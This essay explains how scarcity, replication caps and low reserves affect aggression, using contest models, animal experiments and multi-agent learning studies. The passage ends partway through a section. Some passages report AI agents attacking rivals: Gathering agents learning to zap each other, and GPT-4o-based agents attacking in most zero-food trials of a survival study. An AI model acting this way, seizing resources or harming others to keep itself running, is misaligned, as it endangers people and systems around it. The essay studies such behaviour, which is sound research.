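# How Resource Scarcity and Replication Limits Shape Aggression in Learning Agents

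## Scarcity, replication limits and aggression: what is being asked

Two software agents share a small grid with one patch of apples. Each apple is worth a point. Either agent can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no points by itself, so an agent has reason to fire only if it can collect more apples with its rival gone.

The game is Gathering. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, introduced it to study when agents that learn from experience come to fight. Biologists, economists and students of international relations had long asked the same thing about animals, people and states. One question is about the environment, and asks whether agents attack more when resources run short. The other is about individuals in the same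 environment, and asks whether an agent's resource position (what it holds and can reach, compared with its needs and with what its rivals hold and can reach) predicts whether it will guard what it has or take more. Answering yes to the first question would not settle the second, because a drought might double the number of fights in a population while its rich and poor members start equally many of them.

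Aggression here means any action that reduces another agent's resources, abilities or presence, whatever the motive. This includes firing the beam, stealing, killing and locking a rival out of a shared computer.

### Learning in a world that contains other learners

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number called the reward, and actions followed by more reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, often by giving each action a probability. For example, with an apple to the left and a rival ahead, the agent might step left with 90% probability and fire with 10%. Training changes the policy, so an agent can learn to be hostile without anyone programming hostility into it.

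Such an agent does not aim only at the next reward. It aims at the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. The long-term payoff to agent *i* from a starting state *s*₀ is

V*ᵢ*(*s*₀) = E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ],

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the agent's rewards at successive steps and E is the average over chance and over the agents' choices. At γ = 0.99, a reward 25 steps away keeps about 78% of its value; at γ = 0.9 it keeps about 7%. This matters for fighting, because the beam costs time now and pays, if it pays at all, in apples collected later without interference. An agent that discounts steeply may never find that worthwhile. Patience can make aggression more attractive.

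Systems with several learning agents are usually modeled as Markov games. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines a Markov game by the number of agents, the possible states of the world, each agent's available actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. Transitions and rewards depend on the combined actions of all the agents. For example, an agent that steps towards an apple may earn a point or nothing, depending on where a rival steps.

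The rival is learning too, so the best policy keeps shifting. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this "moving target problem" with rock-paper-scissors. If A always plays rock, B does best with paper, but B's best reply changes as training moves A away from rock. The agents in Gathering do not reason about each other's learning, and each treats the other as part of a changing environment. A firing rate measured at the end of training therefore reflects two policies that shaped each other, rather than a temperament that either agent brought to the game.

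### Greed and fear

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. In the simplest version two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Game theorists write R for the reward each gets when both cooperate, P for the punishment each gets when both defect, T for the temptation payoff to a player who defects against a cooperator, and S for the "sucker" payoff to that cooperator. The game is a social dilemma when

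R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The conditions R > P and R > S make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection and better than being exploited. The condition on 2R ensures that the players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other. Players may still defect out of greed or fear. Greed is present if T > R, because a player then gains by exploiting a cooperator. Fear is present if P > S, because a player who expects the other to defect then does better by defecting too. The numbers below are Leibo and colleagues' examples for three classic games, with T − R and P − S calculated for each.

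| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

A player in Chicken who expects a fight does better to give way, and a player in the Stag Hunt who expects peace gains nothing by breaking it. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both reasons to defect, greed and fear, which is why it is so hard to escape. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses the two words only for these payoff differences, not for emotions. This usage suits software because we can subtract S from P without knowing whether a program feels anything.

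In Gathering, cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies, not single actions, and Leibo and colleagues classify policies by how often they fire. Agents may defect out of greed, the prospect of having every apple to themselves, or fear, the prospect of a rival firing first. Scarcity could strengthen either motive, by raising the value of being alone with the apples or the damage from losing access to them. The remedies differ, since shielding agents from attack would remove the fear but not reduce the greed.

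### Four conditions that share one name

Scarcity is a low supply of a resource relative to what all the agents could use. In practice, the word covers four different conditions. If a field yields 20 units of food a day and ten agents need 2 units each, everyone can eat.

Suppose the yield drops to 10. This is slow supply, which the experimenter produces in Gathering by lengthening the wait before a picked apple returns. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which still uses the game as a standard test, sets that wait at 25 steps.

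If we restore the yield and add ten more agents, food per head is again 1 unit, but the cause is now crowding, and the number of pairs that could fight has risen from 45 to 190. When an experiment creates shortage by adding agents, we therefore cannot attribute all of the extra fighting to hunger.

Distribution is uneven if, with ten agents and the full yield, two agents control 12 units and leave 8 for the other eight. Most agents then go short even though the field produces enough for everyone.

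Finally, low reserves are a condition of a single agent. Reserves are the energy, money or budget an agent holds now, and in many models it stops or dies when they reach zero. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents, programs that choose their actions by generating text, in a world where moving uses 2 units of energy and standing still uses 1. An agent with 20 units that finds no food can move ten times. In their harshest test, two agents began with 20 units each in a world with no food. Because this test combined low reserves with zero supply, it cannot on its own show which condition provoked an attack.

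A shortage in the environment does not necessarily put every agent in a bad position. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which language-model agents take jobs under threat of deactivation, cut the jobs on offer from 12 to 6 a round. The larger models then stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but the three small models stayed active to the end.

### Limits on copying

A replication limit is anything that restricts how many copies or offspring agents can make. It may be a resource requirement for each copy or a cap on the population, and Masumori and Ikegami's world has both. Producing an offspring takes 150 units of energy, as much as 75 moves, and in the runs where agents could attack and share, no agent could reproduce when the population was at 60.

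Requiring food for each copy limits agents much as a food shortage does, because agents with more food can copy themselves sooner. More food does not help when the limit is a cap on population. If the cap is 60 and 60 agents are alive, none can reproduce until one dies, however much food they have. A hungry agent can look for food elsewhere, but foraging cannot open a place in a full population. Abundant food may therefore fail to prevent aggression among agents that are trying to multiply. Removing the cap creates a different problem, because abundant food then leads to crowding. When Masumori and Ikegami switched off attacking and sharing and let the population grow freely in a rich environment, it grew exponentially over 200 steps.

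A replication limit matters only to agents that try to copy themselves, so it has no effect in Gathering, where agents cannot reproduce. A full population also does not always lead agents to compete. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, mostly settled in their food patches once they had ample energy and had reached the reproduction limit.

### Telling defence from expansion

Defensive behaviour is the use of force or exclusion to keep resources an agent already holds. Expansionist behaviour is action to gain resources or control beyond what an agent already holds, at others' expense. Biologists make a similar distinction. *Punish the thief*, a study of how ownership evolves, describes defence as "an aggressive action that reduces a competitor's access to the defended item". In *Political games of attack and defence* (De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues, 2021), attackers spend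 resources to change the status quo in their favour, and defenders spend them to avoid a loss.

To score behaviour this way, an observer needs a record of who held what before the encounter. Force is defensive if it would only keep the actor at its earlier holdings, and expansionist if it would carry the actor past them. If Red has picked apples alone at a patch for a hundred steps and fires at Blue as Blue arrives, Red is defending. If Blue has been picking there and Red walks up and fires, the same two hits are expansionist. If neither has held the patch, a shot to claim it is also expansionist, because it would give the shooter something new. Leibo and colleagues counted how often agents fired while both were in play, which measures aggression well enough but counts defensive and expansionist shots together.

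Behaviour alone does not reveal motive. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) described how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. He observed that states often seek control of land or resources beyond their borders to protect what they have, so a state content with the status quo may expand anyway. An observer would be right to score such a state as expansionist, even if its leaders wanted only safety.

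An experimenter can test motive by changing what the rival is able to do. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) used a game in which two players start with 500 yen each and may press a button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen and costs the other 400. If neither presses, both keep everything. In the notation above, R is 500, T is 400 and S is 100, and P averages 250 if both press equally fast. Greed is then negative (−100) and fear positive (+150). A player who cares only about money should strike only if they think the other is more than 40% likely to strike. In an earlier experiment with this game, by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, nearly half the participants struck when both sides had a button, but only 1 in 26 did when the opponent had none. Removing the threat eliminated almost all of the aggression, which is good evidence that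 it came from fear rather than spite.

### Who attacks: three rival predictions

One prediction is that agents in need are more likely to attack. Jervis argues that a hunter who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to abandon the stag for a rabbit, even if he trusts his companions, because he would die if they let him down. Leaving a hunt harms nobody directly, but Jervis extends the point to states that are easy to destroy, which have reason to attack first at slight provocation. If this is right, an agent should attack less often as its reserves rise, with supply and payoffs held fixed.

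The same article also supports the opposite prediction, that well-supplied agents are the ones that attack. A state that is safe because it is stronger than the others can use that position to exploit them. Similarly, an agent with large reserves has enough resources to fight and to survive a loss, so attacks should become more common as reserves rise.

Alternatively, an agent's resource position may predict little about its aggression once an observer knows the agents' goals and payoffs. In the test where each agent had 20 units of energy and there was no food, Masumori and Ikegami found that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while those running on GPT-4.1 or on either of two Claude models from Anthropic never did. All had the same reserves, so something other than resource position accounted for the difference. However, the percentages are consistent with only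 six trials per model, and the comparison doesn't show how any one model would have behaved with more energy. Showing that position predicts little would require varying the reserves while keeping the model the same.

Conflict need not rise or fall steadily as resources become scarcer. In the equilibrium that De Dreu and colleagues analyse, conflict is most intense when the attacker has about one-third fewer resources than the defender, and least intense when the attacker has less than half the defender's resources. Comparing only very poor agents with very rich ones would therefore miss the peak.

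Theory, experiment and observation help in different ways to choose among these predictions. *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* (De Dreu, Gross and Reddmann, 2022) uses all three. In its experiment, three attackers faced three defenders. Each person had 20 units to keep or spend on the contest, and in some rounds whatever they kept had a 40% chance of being destroyed. This risk to reserves does not exactly match any of the four scarcities. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, the risk raises average spending on attack from 5.41 to 10.25 and on defence from 7.25 to 10.19. Goods that may be destroyed are less worth saving, so fighting has a lower opportunity cost, which is the value an agent gives up by doing it. This theoretical result follows from the assumptions that players are selfish and indifferent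 to risk. The theorems on POWER, the average value an agent could obtain from a state across many possible goals, likewise establish what follows from their assumptions.

In the laboratory, spending on attack rose from 7.8 to 11.0 when the attackers' savings were at risk. Risk had few effects on defence, although defence should have risen clearly in equilibrium. Because the experimenters imposed the risk themselves, they could identify it as the cause of the extra spending on attack, at least among the people they tested and under those rules. The same study also used records of disputes between states, and found more wars to overturn the status quo where the aggressor's economy and climate had been volatile beforehand. Such records show that a pattern exists outside the laboratory, but they are weaker evidence of cause, since a failing government could produce both an unstable economy and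 a war. Simulations with learning agents offer more control than either method because the experimenter sets the apples, the reserves and the rewards. But the experimenter also decides how much an agent loses by fighting, and a different choice might have produced a different result.

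## Contest models: when fighting pays, and which side attacks

Biologists use the Hawk-Dove game to work out how much a population will fight when fights can cause injury. Two animals meet over a resource, such as a carcass or a nest hole. An animal playing Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or gets hurt. An animal playing Dove displays at its rival but retreats if attacked. Getting the resource adds V to an animal's expected offspring, and losing a fight subtracts C. Natural selection therefore favours the strategy with the higher payoff, much as training favours actions that earn more reward. *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) gives the standard payoffs, shown here for the player on the left.

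| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose a share *p* of the population plays Hawk. On average a Hawk gets

*p*(V − C)/2 + (1 − *p*)V,

and a Dove gets (1 − *p*)V/2. While Hawks do better they leave more offspring and *p* rises, and while Doves do better it falls. It settles where the two averages are equal, which is at

*p* = V/C, if V is less than C.

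If V is C or more, Hawks do better than Doves as long as any Doves remain, so the whole population ends up playing Hawk. Biologists call a strategy like this evolutionarily stable because a rare mutant that behaves differently cannot spread. In the table below, C is 10 and V varies. A fight happens only when two Hawks meet, so the share of encounters that become fights is *p*².

| V | Animals playing Hawk | Encounters that become fights | Average payoff |
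|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 80% | 64% | 0.80 |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

When the value of the prize quadruples from V = 2 to V = 8, fights become sixteen times as common, but the animals are no better off because injuries cancel the entire gain.

Hawks also become more common when Doves lose more by settling a contest peacefully. In a worked example from the College of the Holy Cross, the resource is worth 50, an injury is worth −100, and two Doves each lose 10 by displaying at each other before one gives way. The loss from displaying raises the share of Hawks from 50% to 58%.

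Every animal in this game faces the same V and C, so we can use their ratio to predict how much fighting will occur in a population, but not which individuals will start it.

### Scarcity changes both the prize and the cost

Scarcity may raise both V and C, so it does not necessarily raise aggression. A seed is worth more to a starving bird than to a full one, but an injury may also harm a starving bird more, since it has less energy to heal with and is less able to survive a day without feeding. Suppose a hard winter raises V from 4 to 6. If C stays at 10, the share of Hawks rises from 40% to 60%. If C rises to 15, the share stays at 40%, and if C rises to 20, it falls to 30%. Scarcity may also make each item smaller, which would lower V. These effects have to be measured, because the game does not determine which is larger.

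In the contest model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) describe in *Economics of Conflict*, scarcity reduces conflict because there is less to win. Two sides spend resources on weapons, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. Each side spends 25 units if the prize is 100, but only 12.5 if the prize shrinks to 50.

Grossman and Mendoza (2002), in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, looked for an assumption that would reverse this. The people in their model divide their time between leisure and competing for a common pool of resources. In equilibrium the share of time each person spends competing is

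R = [α + *q*′(E) × E × (*v* − *x*)] / γ, up to a maximum of 1.

E is the supply per person, α and γ are the weights people put on consumption and leisure, and *v* − *x* is how much better it is to survive than to die. The term *q*′(E) is how much one more unit of consumption raises the chance of surviving. If consumption does not affect survival, *q*′(E) is zero, and people spend α/γ of their time competing no matter how scarce resources are.

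For example, let α be 1, γ be 4 and *v* − *x* be 10. If 1% more consumption adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of surviving, *q*′(E) × E is 0.1, and people spend half their time competing. If scarcity doubles *q*′(E) × E to 0.2, they spend three-quarters of their time competing. Scarcity increases competition in this model only because Grossman and Mendoza assume that a given percentage of extra food improves survival more when food is short. That assumption is reasonable near starvation, but much less so for resources that agents can lose without dying. Their measure of time spent competing, R, includes peaceful scrambling as well as violence, so a rise in R need not mean more attacks.

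The formula also distinguishes temporary shortages from permanent ones. In a temporary shortage, people still expect a good life afterwards, so *v* − *x* stays high and they compete hard to reach it. A permanent shortage makes survival worth less, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Better prospects alone can increase competition today. If *q*′(E) × E stays at 0.1 but people come to expect richer times, so that *v* − *x* rises from 10 to 15, they spend 62.5% of their time competing instead of 50%.

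### Do hungry animals attack more?

To predict which individuals will fight, biologists have given each animal in the Hawk-Dove game its own energy reserves. Each animal does best by maximising its chance of surviving the non-breeding period. The stable rule is to play Hawk when reserves are below a critical level, which changes with the time of day, and Dove otherwise. It is stable because an animal that breaks it is more likely to die.

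A made-up case shows why such a threshold makes sense. Suppose a bird has an even chance of winning a fight over food, and losing carries a 20% risk of death. A bird with low reserves has a 60% chance of starving without the food and a 10% chance with it. Its risk of death is 60% if it retreats and 39% if it fights. For a well-fed bird, whose chance of starving is 2% without the food and 1% with it, fighting raises the risk of death from 2% to about 11%. Both birds face the same odds and dangers in the fight, but only the hungry one should fight. The reasoning is similar to the energy budget rule, under which an animal that expects to starve on an average return prefers a gamble.

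In this version of the game, a larger proportion of animals play Hawk when food becomes less reliable or when staying alive takes more energy. The animals with the lowest reserves start the fights. Both results follow from letting reserves determine survival, and neither holds in every model that includes hunger.

Dugatkin and Dugatkin (2011), in *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions*, simulated a population with seven inherited ways of judging food. Some animals judged it accurately, some always overestimated or always underestimated it, and the rest misjudged it only when hungry or only when comparatively full. An animal was ready to fight if it judged an item to be worth more than the average of 50 units. The winner took 75% of the item, and the loser lost up to three-quarters of the food already in its gut. Animals that always overestimated food took over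 the population in 269 of 360 runs, and those that overestimated it only when hungry did so in the other 91. Most runs therefore favored readiness to fight whether or not the animal was hungry. Losers gave up food and some fighting ability but were never killed or maimed, so even a well-fed animal had little reason to avoid fighting. Hunger would probably matter more if fights could be fatal, as in the bird example.

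In *Aggressive behaviours, food deprivation and the foraging gene*, Wang and Sokolowski (2017) tested how hunger affects aggression in male fruit flies. They used three strains, including two natural types, rovers and sitters, that carry different versions of a gene affecting how flies search for food. They gave half the flies no food for a day, then put each of 66 pairs in a small arena with a drop of yeast paste and counted nine kinds of behaviour for ten minutes. If hunger drives aggression, the deprived flies should have fought more.

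Hungry pairs of flies made fewer wing threats than fed pairs and fenced less with their legs, both in attack and in defence. Head-to-head fighting, the most intense behaviour, did not differ significantly, and neither did a combined score for offensive behaviour. The hungry flies had lost weight, so the food deprivation had worked. They moved onto the food as often as fed flies did, so general weakness does not explain the result. A fly's strain predicted its behaviour better than hunger did, with significant differences between strains in eight of the nine behaviours and between hungry and fed flies in four.

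One day without food did not make these flies more aggressive. But both flies in each pair had received the same treatment, so the experiment does not show whether a hungry fly will attack a well-fed one. Wang and Sokolowski also cite experiments on other invertebrates and on vertebrates in which limited feeding increased offensive behaviour or improved an animal's chance of winning.

### When a resource is worth defending

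In 1964 the biologist Jerram Brown proposed the principle of economic defendability, under which animals should defend a resource when the extra food they gain by excluding rivals outweighs what they lose by defending it. The principle predicts that animals will defend food most when it is moderately abundant.

Suppose an animal can eat at most 10 units a day. If it tolerates one rival, the two split the patch evenly. Driving the rival away uses 3 units of energy.

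| Daily yield of the patch | Net gain from sharing | Net gain from defending | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Share |
| 10 | 5 | 7 | Defend |
| 20 | 10 | 7 | Share |

A poor patch yields too little to make defending it worthwhile, and a rich patch feeds both animals even if neither defends it. With these numbers, defence is worthwhile when the yield is between 6 and 14. A fall from 20 to 10 would therefore start fights, and a further fall to 4 would end them. Comparing only the extremes would miss the peak between them, as in the contests that De Dreu and colleagues analysed.

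Crowding works differently because each extra intruder increases what the animal loses by defending its patch. Excluding the rival never gains this animal more than 5 units, so if crowding pushes the loss above 5, the animal is better off not defending, whatever the yield. Cutting the food supply and adding competitors both reduce food per head, but a food cut may make an animal start defending its patch, while added competitors may make it stop.

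### Ownership and the animals it shuts out

The owner of a resource often keeps it without a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) tried to explain this by differences between the two rivals. The resource may be worth more to one of them, one may be the better fighter, or they may differ in a way that affects neither value nor fighting ability. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that the third kind of difference exists in reality, but analysed it because it shows how a convention alone can settle a contest.

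The convention they studied, called Bourgeois, is to play Hawk as the owner and Dove as the intruder. If everyone follows it, nobody gets hurt. An animal that is the owner half the time gets V in those encounters and nothing in the others, an average of V/2. A mutant that always plays Hawk also gets V when it is the owner, but when it is the intruder it has to fight, for an average payoff of (V − C)/2. This is negative if V is less than C, so the mutant does worse and the convention is stable. With V = 8 and C = 10, Bourgeois animals average 4, while the mixture of Hawks and Doves averages 0.8.

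This argument assumes that an intruder will later become an owner. Grafen considered animals for which that is not true. Suppose territories last a long time, animals cannot breed without one, and vacant territories are rare. An intruder that respects ownership will then probably die without offspring. C is the future breeding an animal gives up if it fights and loses instead of retreating. This intruder has almost none to give up, so C is close to zero even if losing means death.

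Suppose an owner can expect 10 offspring, and an intruder that waits has a 2% chance of finding a vacancy. Waiting then yields an expected 0.2 offspring, while an attack with only a 5% chance of success yields 0.5, even if every defeat is fatal. Grafen named this the desperado effect. Respect for ownership undermines itself here because it leaves some animals with no reason to respect it. Owners that fight better than intruders cannot prevent these attacks by displaying their strength, since an intruder with no other way to breed should attack even at poor odds.

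A well-fed agent can still be a desperado if it lacks a place to breed. But some disadvantages are temporary. If older animals always win, a young one can wait its turn, and fighting would put that future at risk. Waiting doesn't help a small adult if larger adults always win. Speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, which disappear within hours while new ones form. A butterfly that gives way will soon find another patch, so it loses little by respecting ownership.

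All this may be hard to see in the field. Grafen points out that an animal looking for a weak owner will test several and quickly leave most of them, so an observer will record many victories for owners and few real fights. Each retreat looks like respect for ownership, even if the animal is preparing to fight for a territory.

Ownership can survive if non-owners have somewhere else to go. In the model in *Punish the thief*, intruders can learn how likely each owner is to attack. Suppose a thief takes 3 units whether or not the owner fights, and an owner who fights loses 1 more. If thieves visit a passive owner on 80% of occasions and a known fighter on 20%, the passive owner loses 2.4 units on average and the fighter only 0.8. Fighting benefits the owner by deterring later thefts, even though it never stops the one in progress. Aggression in owners and caution in intruders each make the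 other more useful.

The researchers tested this by simulating 1,000 individuals for 20,000 generations, half of them with territories and half without. The populations began with no defence and no caution. High defence and low theft could evolve even when defence had no effect on the amount stolen. In some runs, this didn't happen because owners lost too much by fighting. Ownership was established again when 10% of the population was made tough, so that they lost only a fifth as much as usual when they fought as owners.

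In this simulation, individuals without a territory could always forage on unclaimed land, and intruders entered territories to steal food, not to take them over. Grafen's intruders had no land to retreat to and no other way to breed. The two results are consistent because a threat deters only an intruder that has something to lose.

Possession can also change an individual's behaviour within minutes. *The Decision to Fight or Flee* (Stevenson and Rillich, 2012) reviews experiments on male field crickets, which normally avoid rivals for hours after losing a fight. A loser that occupied an artificial shelter became aggressive again and often beat an aggressive intruder. The effect appeared after 2 minutes, peaked at 15, and declined 15 minutes after the experimenters removed the shelter. Drugs that block octopamine, an insect counterpart of adrenaline, prevented the effect. Occupying the shelter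 restored the cricket's aggression without changing its size or strength. An observer who saw only the final fight could mistake this effect of ownership for a fixed trait.

### Fighting to the death

Most animals stop fighting before they are killed. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar, explains the exceptions with a model in which a fight ends when one animal gives up or dies. Whether fighting to the death is worthwhile depends largely on how valuable the prize is compared with the animal's future. For example, a male that may never meet another female has little future reproduction to lose by fighting to the death over one.

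Liu and Hao (2019), in *Effect of variation in objective resource value on extreme male combat*, studied the parasitic wasp *Anastatus disparis*. Females mate only once, so a mated female rejects males and has no value to them. Liu and Hao put four males in an arena for three hours, with a virgin female in 23 trials and a mated one in 21. With a virgin present, about 70% of the males were injured, and 35% had severe injuries, such as the loss of two legs. With a mated female, severe injuries fell to 18%. When the experimenters hid the female, it made no difference whether she had mated, probably because the males could not tell. The female's size and number of eggs had no detectable effect either, although these females varied little in size.

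The males responded to the value of the prize once they could judge it. The experiment did not vary their future prospects, so it tests only half of Enquist and Leimar's explanation. Males of another group of wasps, *Melittobia*, fight any male they meet regardless of the prize's value, seemingly because they have short lives and few chances to mate.

The value of the future has the opposite effect in Grossman and Mendoza's model, where people who expect a better life compete harder. The results differ because fighting is more dangerous for the wasp, which risks the rest of its life and so has reason to be cautious when its prospects are good. For the people in Grossman and Mendoza's model, competing takes only time and brings in food that keeps them alive, so better prospects give them more reason to compete. Grossman and Mendoza note that people would compete less if competing could itself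 be deadly. To predict how an agent with good prospects will behave, we need to know whether it is more likely to lose them by fighting or by running short of resources.

### The paradox of power

The economist Jack Hirshleifer modeled conflict between a richer side and a poorer one. In his model, as set out by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. The two sides' output goes into a common pool, and each side's share of the pool equals its share of the total resources used for fighting.

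Suppose the richer side has 140 units and the poorer has 60. If they spend F₁ and F₂ on fighting, the pool contains 200 − F₁ − F₂, and the richer side's payoff is

F₁/(F₁ + F₂) × (200 − F₁ − F₂) = 200F₁/(F₁ + F₂) − F₁.

The richer side gains by fighting more until 200F₂/(F₁ + F₂)² falls to 1. For the poorer side, the condition is 200F₁/(F₁ + F₂)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if F₁ = F₂ = 50. The richer side then commits 36% of its resources to fighting and the poorer side 83%. The pool contains 100 units, and each side gets 50.

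Hirshleifer used the term "paradox of power" for the poorer side's tendency to catch up. A unit of production adds to a pool that both sides share, while a unit of fighting increases one side's share of whatever the other produces. The poorer side has more of the other's output to gain and less of its own to lose. It still ends up with less than the 60 it would have had if both sides had disarmed and kept their own output. Both sides spend the same amount on fighting, but that amount is a larger proportion of what the poorer side has. Poverty would therefore predict aggression measured as a percentage of an agent's budget, but not aggression measured in units spent or shots fired.

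The exact equality depends on the poorer side having at least 50 units to spend. If the resources are 160 and 40, the poorer side spends all 40 and the richer about 49. The richer side then gets 61 units and the poorer 49, a smaller gap than they started with.

The result also depends on how decisive fighting is. In the general model, a side's share is F₁ᵐ/(F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ), where a larger *m* gives a greater advantage to the side that spends more. If the two sides again start with 140 and 60, the poorer side wants to spend more than it has once *m* exceeds 1.5. At *m* = 4 it spends everything, while the richer side spends about 75 and takes 71% of the pool, slightly above the 70% of resources it began with. This agrees with the conclusion of Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

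In this model, all output can be captured and both sides are equally productive. If one side is instead four times as productive as the other, and both have enough resources to spend as much as they prefer, the less productive side spends twice as much on fighting and takes two-thirds of the pool when *m* = 1. However large its reserves, it gives up less output by fighting. Poor agents are often unproductive as well, so the effects of poverty and low productivity are easy to confuse. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also warn that when production has diminishing returns, sides with unequal resources won't necessarily spend equally on fighting.

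Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people. Participants' choices were much closer to the selfish equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome, which would have earned the group more. But they gradually became more cooperative, especially when they kept the same partner, so repeated contact can reduce conflict that the model treats as a single encounter.

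Group membership can reverse the pattern. *The paradox of power revisited* models people who fight over resources inside their group while the group as a whole fights others. Less productive members have the advantage inside the group because they give up less by arming. More productive groups have the advantage over other groups because they can mobilise resources more easily. A poor agent may therefore do well against its own partners even though its group loses to a richer one.

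In Hirshleifer's model, the same spending protects a side's output and captures the other's. *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (2025) separates attack from defence by letting only one side attack. If the attacker wins, it takes the defender's output; otherwise, each side keeps its own. If the defender has 100 units and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, the defender spends about 28 units and the attacker about 17. The defender spends more, even if it has no special dislike of losses, because its spending protects its own output.

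In this example, the attacker spends 17 units on the attack whether it starts with 20 or 200. If it has fewer than 17, it spends everything on the attack and produces nothing, so having more would make its attack larger. Above that level, the size of the attack depends mainly on how much it can take from the defender. Need may lead a poor agent to spend a larger share of its resources on an attack, but it doesn't give the agent more to spend.

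### Attacking before a decline

A strong side may also attack because it expects to become weak. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell traced this kind of war to a commitment problem, which arises when a rival cannot make a binding promise about what it will do after it grows stronger. Such an attack is preventive, whereas a pre-emptive attack, like those in the button game of Mifune and colleagues, is made out of fear that the rival is about to strike.

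Suppose sides A and B divide 100 units a year for two years. If they go to war, the winner gets everything from then on, and each side would lose 20 units by fighting. A has a 70% chance of winning this year but only 30% next year. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 units. If it waits, the most B can offer this year is all 100 units. Next year B needs to offer only 10, because that is all A could then expect from a war (0.3 × 100 − 20). A can therefore expect at most 110 units from waiting, so it attacks now.

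Both sides would do better with a deal that gave A 65 units a year. A would receive 130 in total, and B would receive 70 instead of the 40 it can expect from a war now. But next year B will be strong enough to abandon the deal, and B cannot prove today that it won't. An outside authority able to enforce the agreement would remove A's reason for attacking, and so would a slower decline in A's chance of winning. If that chance fell only to 50%, waiting could be worth as much as 130 to A, and B could prevent the war by giving A enough units.

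Caring about the future makes this war more likely. If A cared only about the current year, war would be worth 50 to it and B could easily offer more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas reach the same conclusion for rivals that settle one period at a time. Fighting can change the balance of power for years, so a side that values the future enough may fight even when it knows the other's strength exactly and would gain from settling today.

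A is the stronger side when it attacks, and its reserves need not be low. It attacks because it cannot count on keeping its 70% chance of winning. If it could, B would have to offer it at least 50 units next year, and A would have no reason to attack. An observer who recorded only current strength might wrongly attribute the attack to confidence.

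## Low reserves and risk-taking

In the contest models, an agent attacks when it expects to do better by fighting than by retreating. Low reserves can also change whether an agent prefers a certain return or an uncertain one, even when no rival is present. If the return from attacking is less certain than the return from gathering, an agent with low reserves may attack because it needs to take the risk.

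### The energy budget rule

Suppose a small bird in winter needs 10 units of energy by nightfall to survive until morning. One feeding place always gives 8 units. Another gives either 4 or 12 with equal probability, so it also averages 8. The bird will certainly starve at the steady place but has a 50% chance of surviving at the variable one. If it needs only 6 units, the steady place is the better choice, because the bird will certainly survive there but would have a 50% chance of starving at the variable one.

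Under the energy budget rule, an animal should be risk-prone if it expects to fall short of what it needs, and risk-averse if it expects to have enough. A risk-prone animal prefers the more variable of two options with the same average, and a risk-averse animal prefers the less variable one. A bird that needs 10 units to survive gambles because 8 units are no more use to it than 4.

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, review the derivation that David Stephens published in 1981. Let μ be the bird's average reserves at dusk, σ their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) and R the amount it needs. If reserves follow a bell curve, the chance of surviving the night is

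P(survive) = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If μ is less than R, a larger σ makes the fraction smaller and improves the bird's chances. If μ is more than R, the fraction is negative, and a larger σ brings it closer to zero and makes survival less likely.

### From juncos to ants

Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested the idea in 1980 with yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021) describes how the birds chose between a feeder that always held the same number of seeds and one whose number of seeds varied around the same average. Juncos getting plenty of energy preferred the constant feeder, and those getting too little preferred the variable one. In a related experiment, birds whose intake just covered their daily energy needs preferred the constant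 reward or had no preference.

Later experiments supported the rule less clearly. Alex Kacelnik and co-authors reviewed them in 1996 and 2013 and judged the support weak. Lim and colleagues point out that the failures tended to involve larger species. A small bird can die after one day without enough food, but a larger animal can usually make up the shortfall later, so a daily energy requirement matters less to it.

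Lim and colleagues also revised the rule by asking how much an animal loses by breaking it. The table below applies their method to an animal that needs 10 units and chooses between a constant option and a variable one with a standard deviation of 2.

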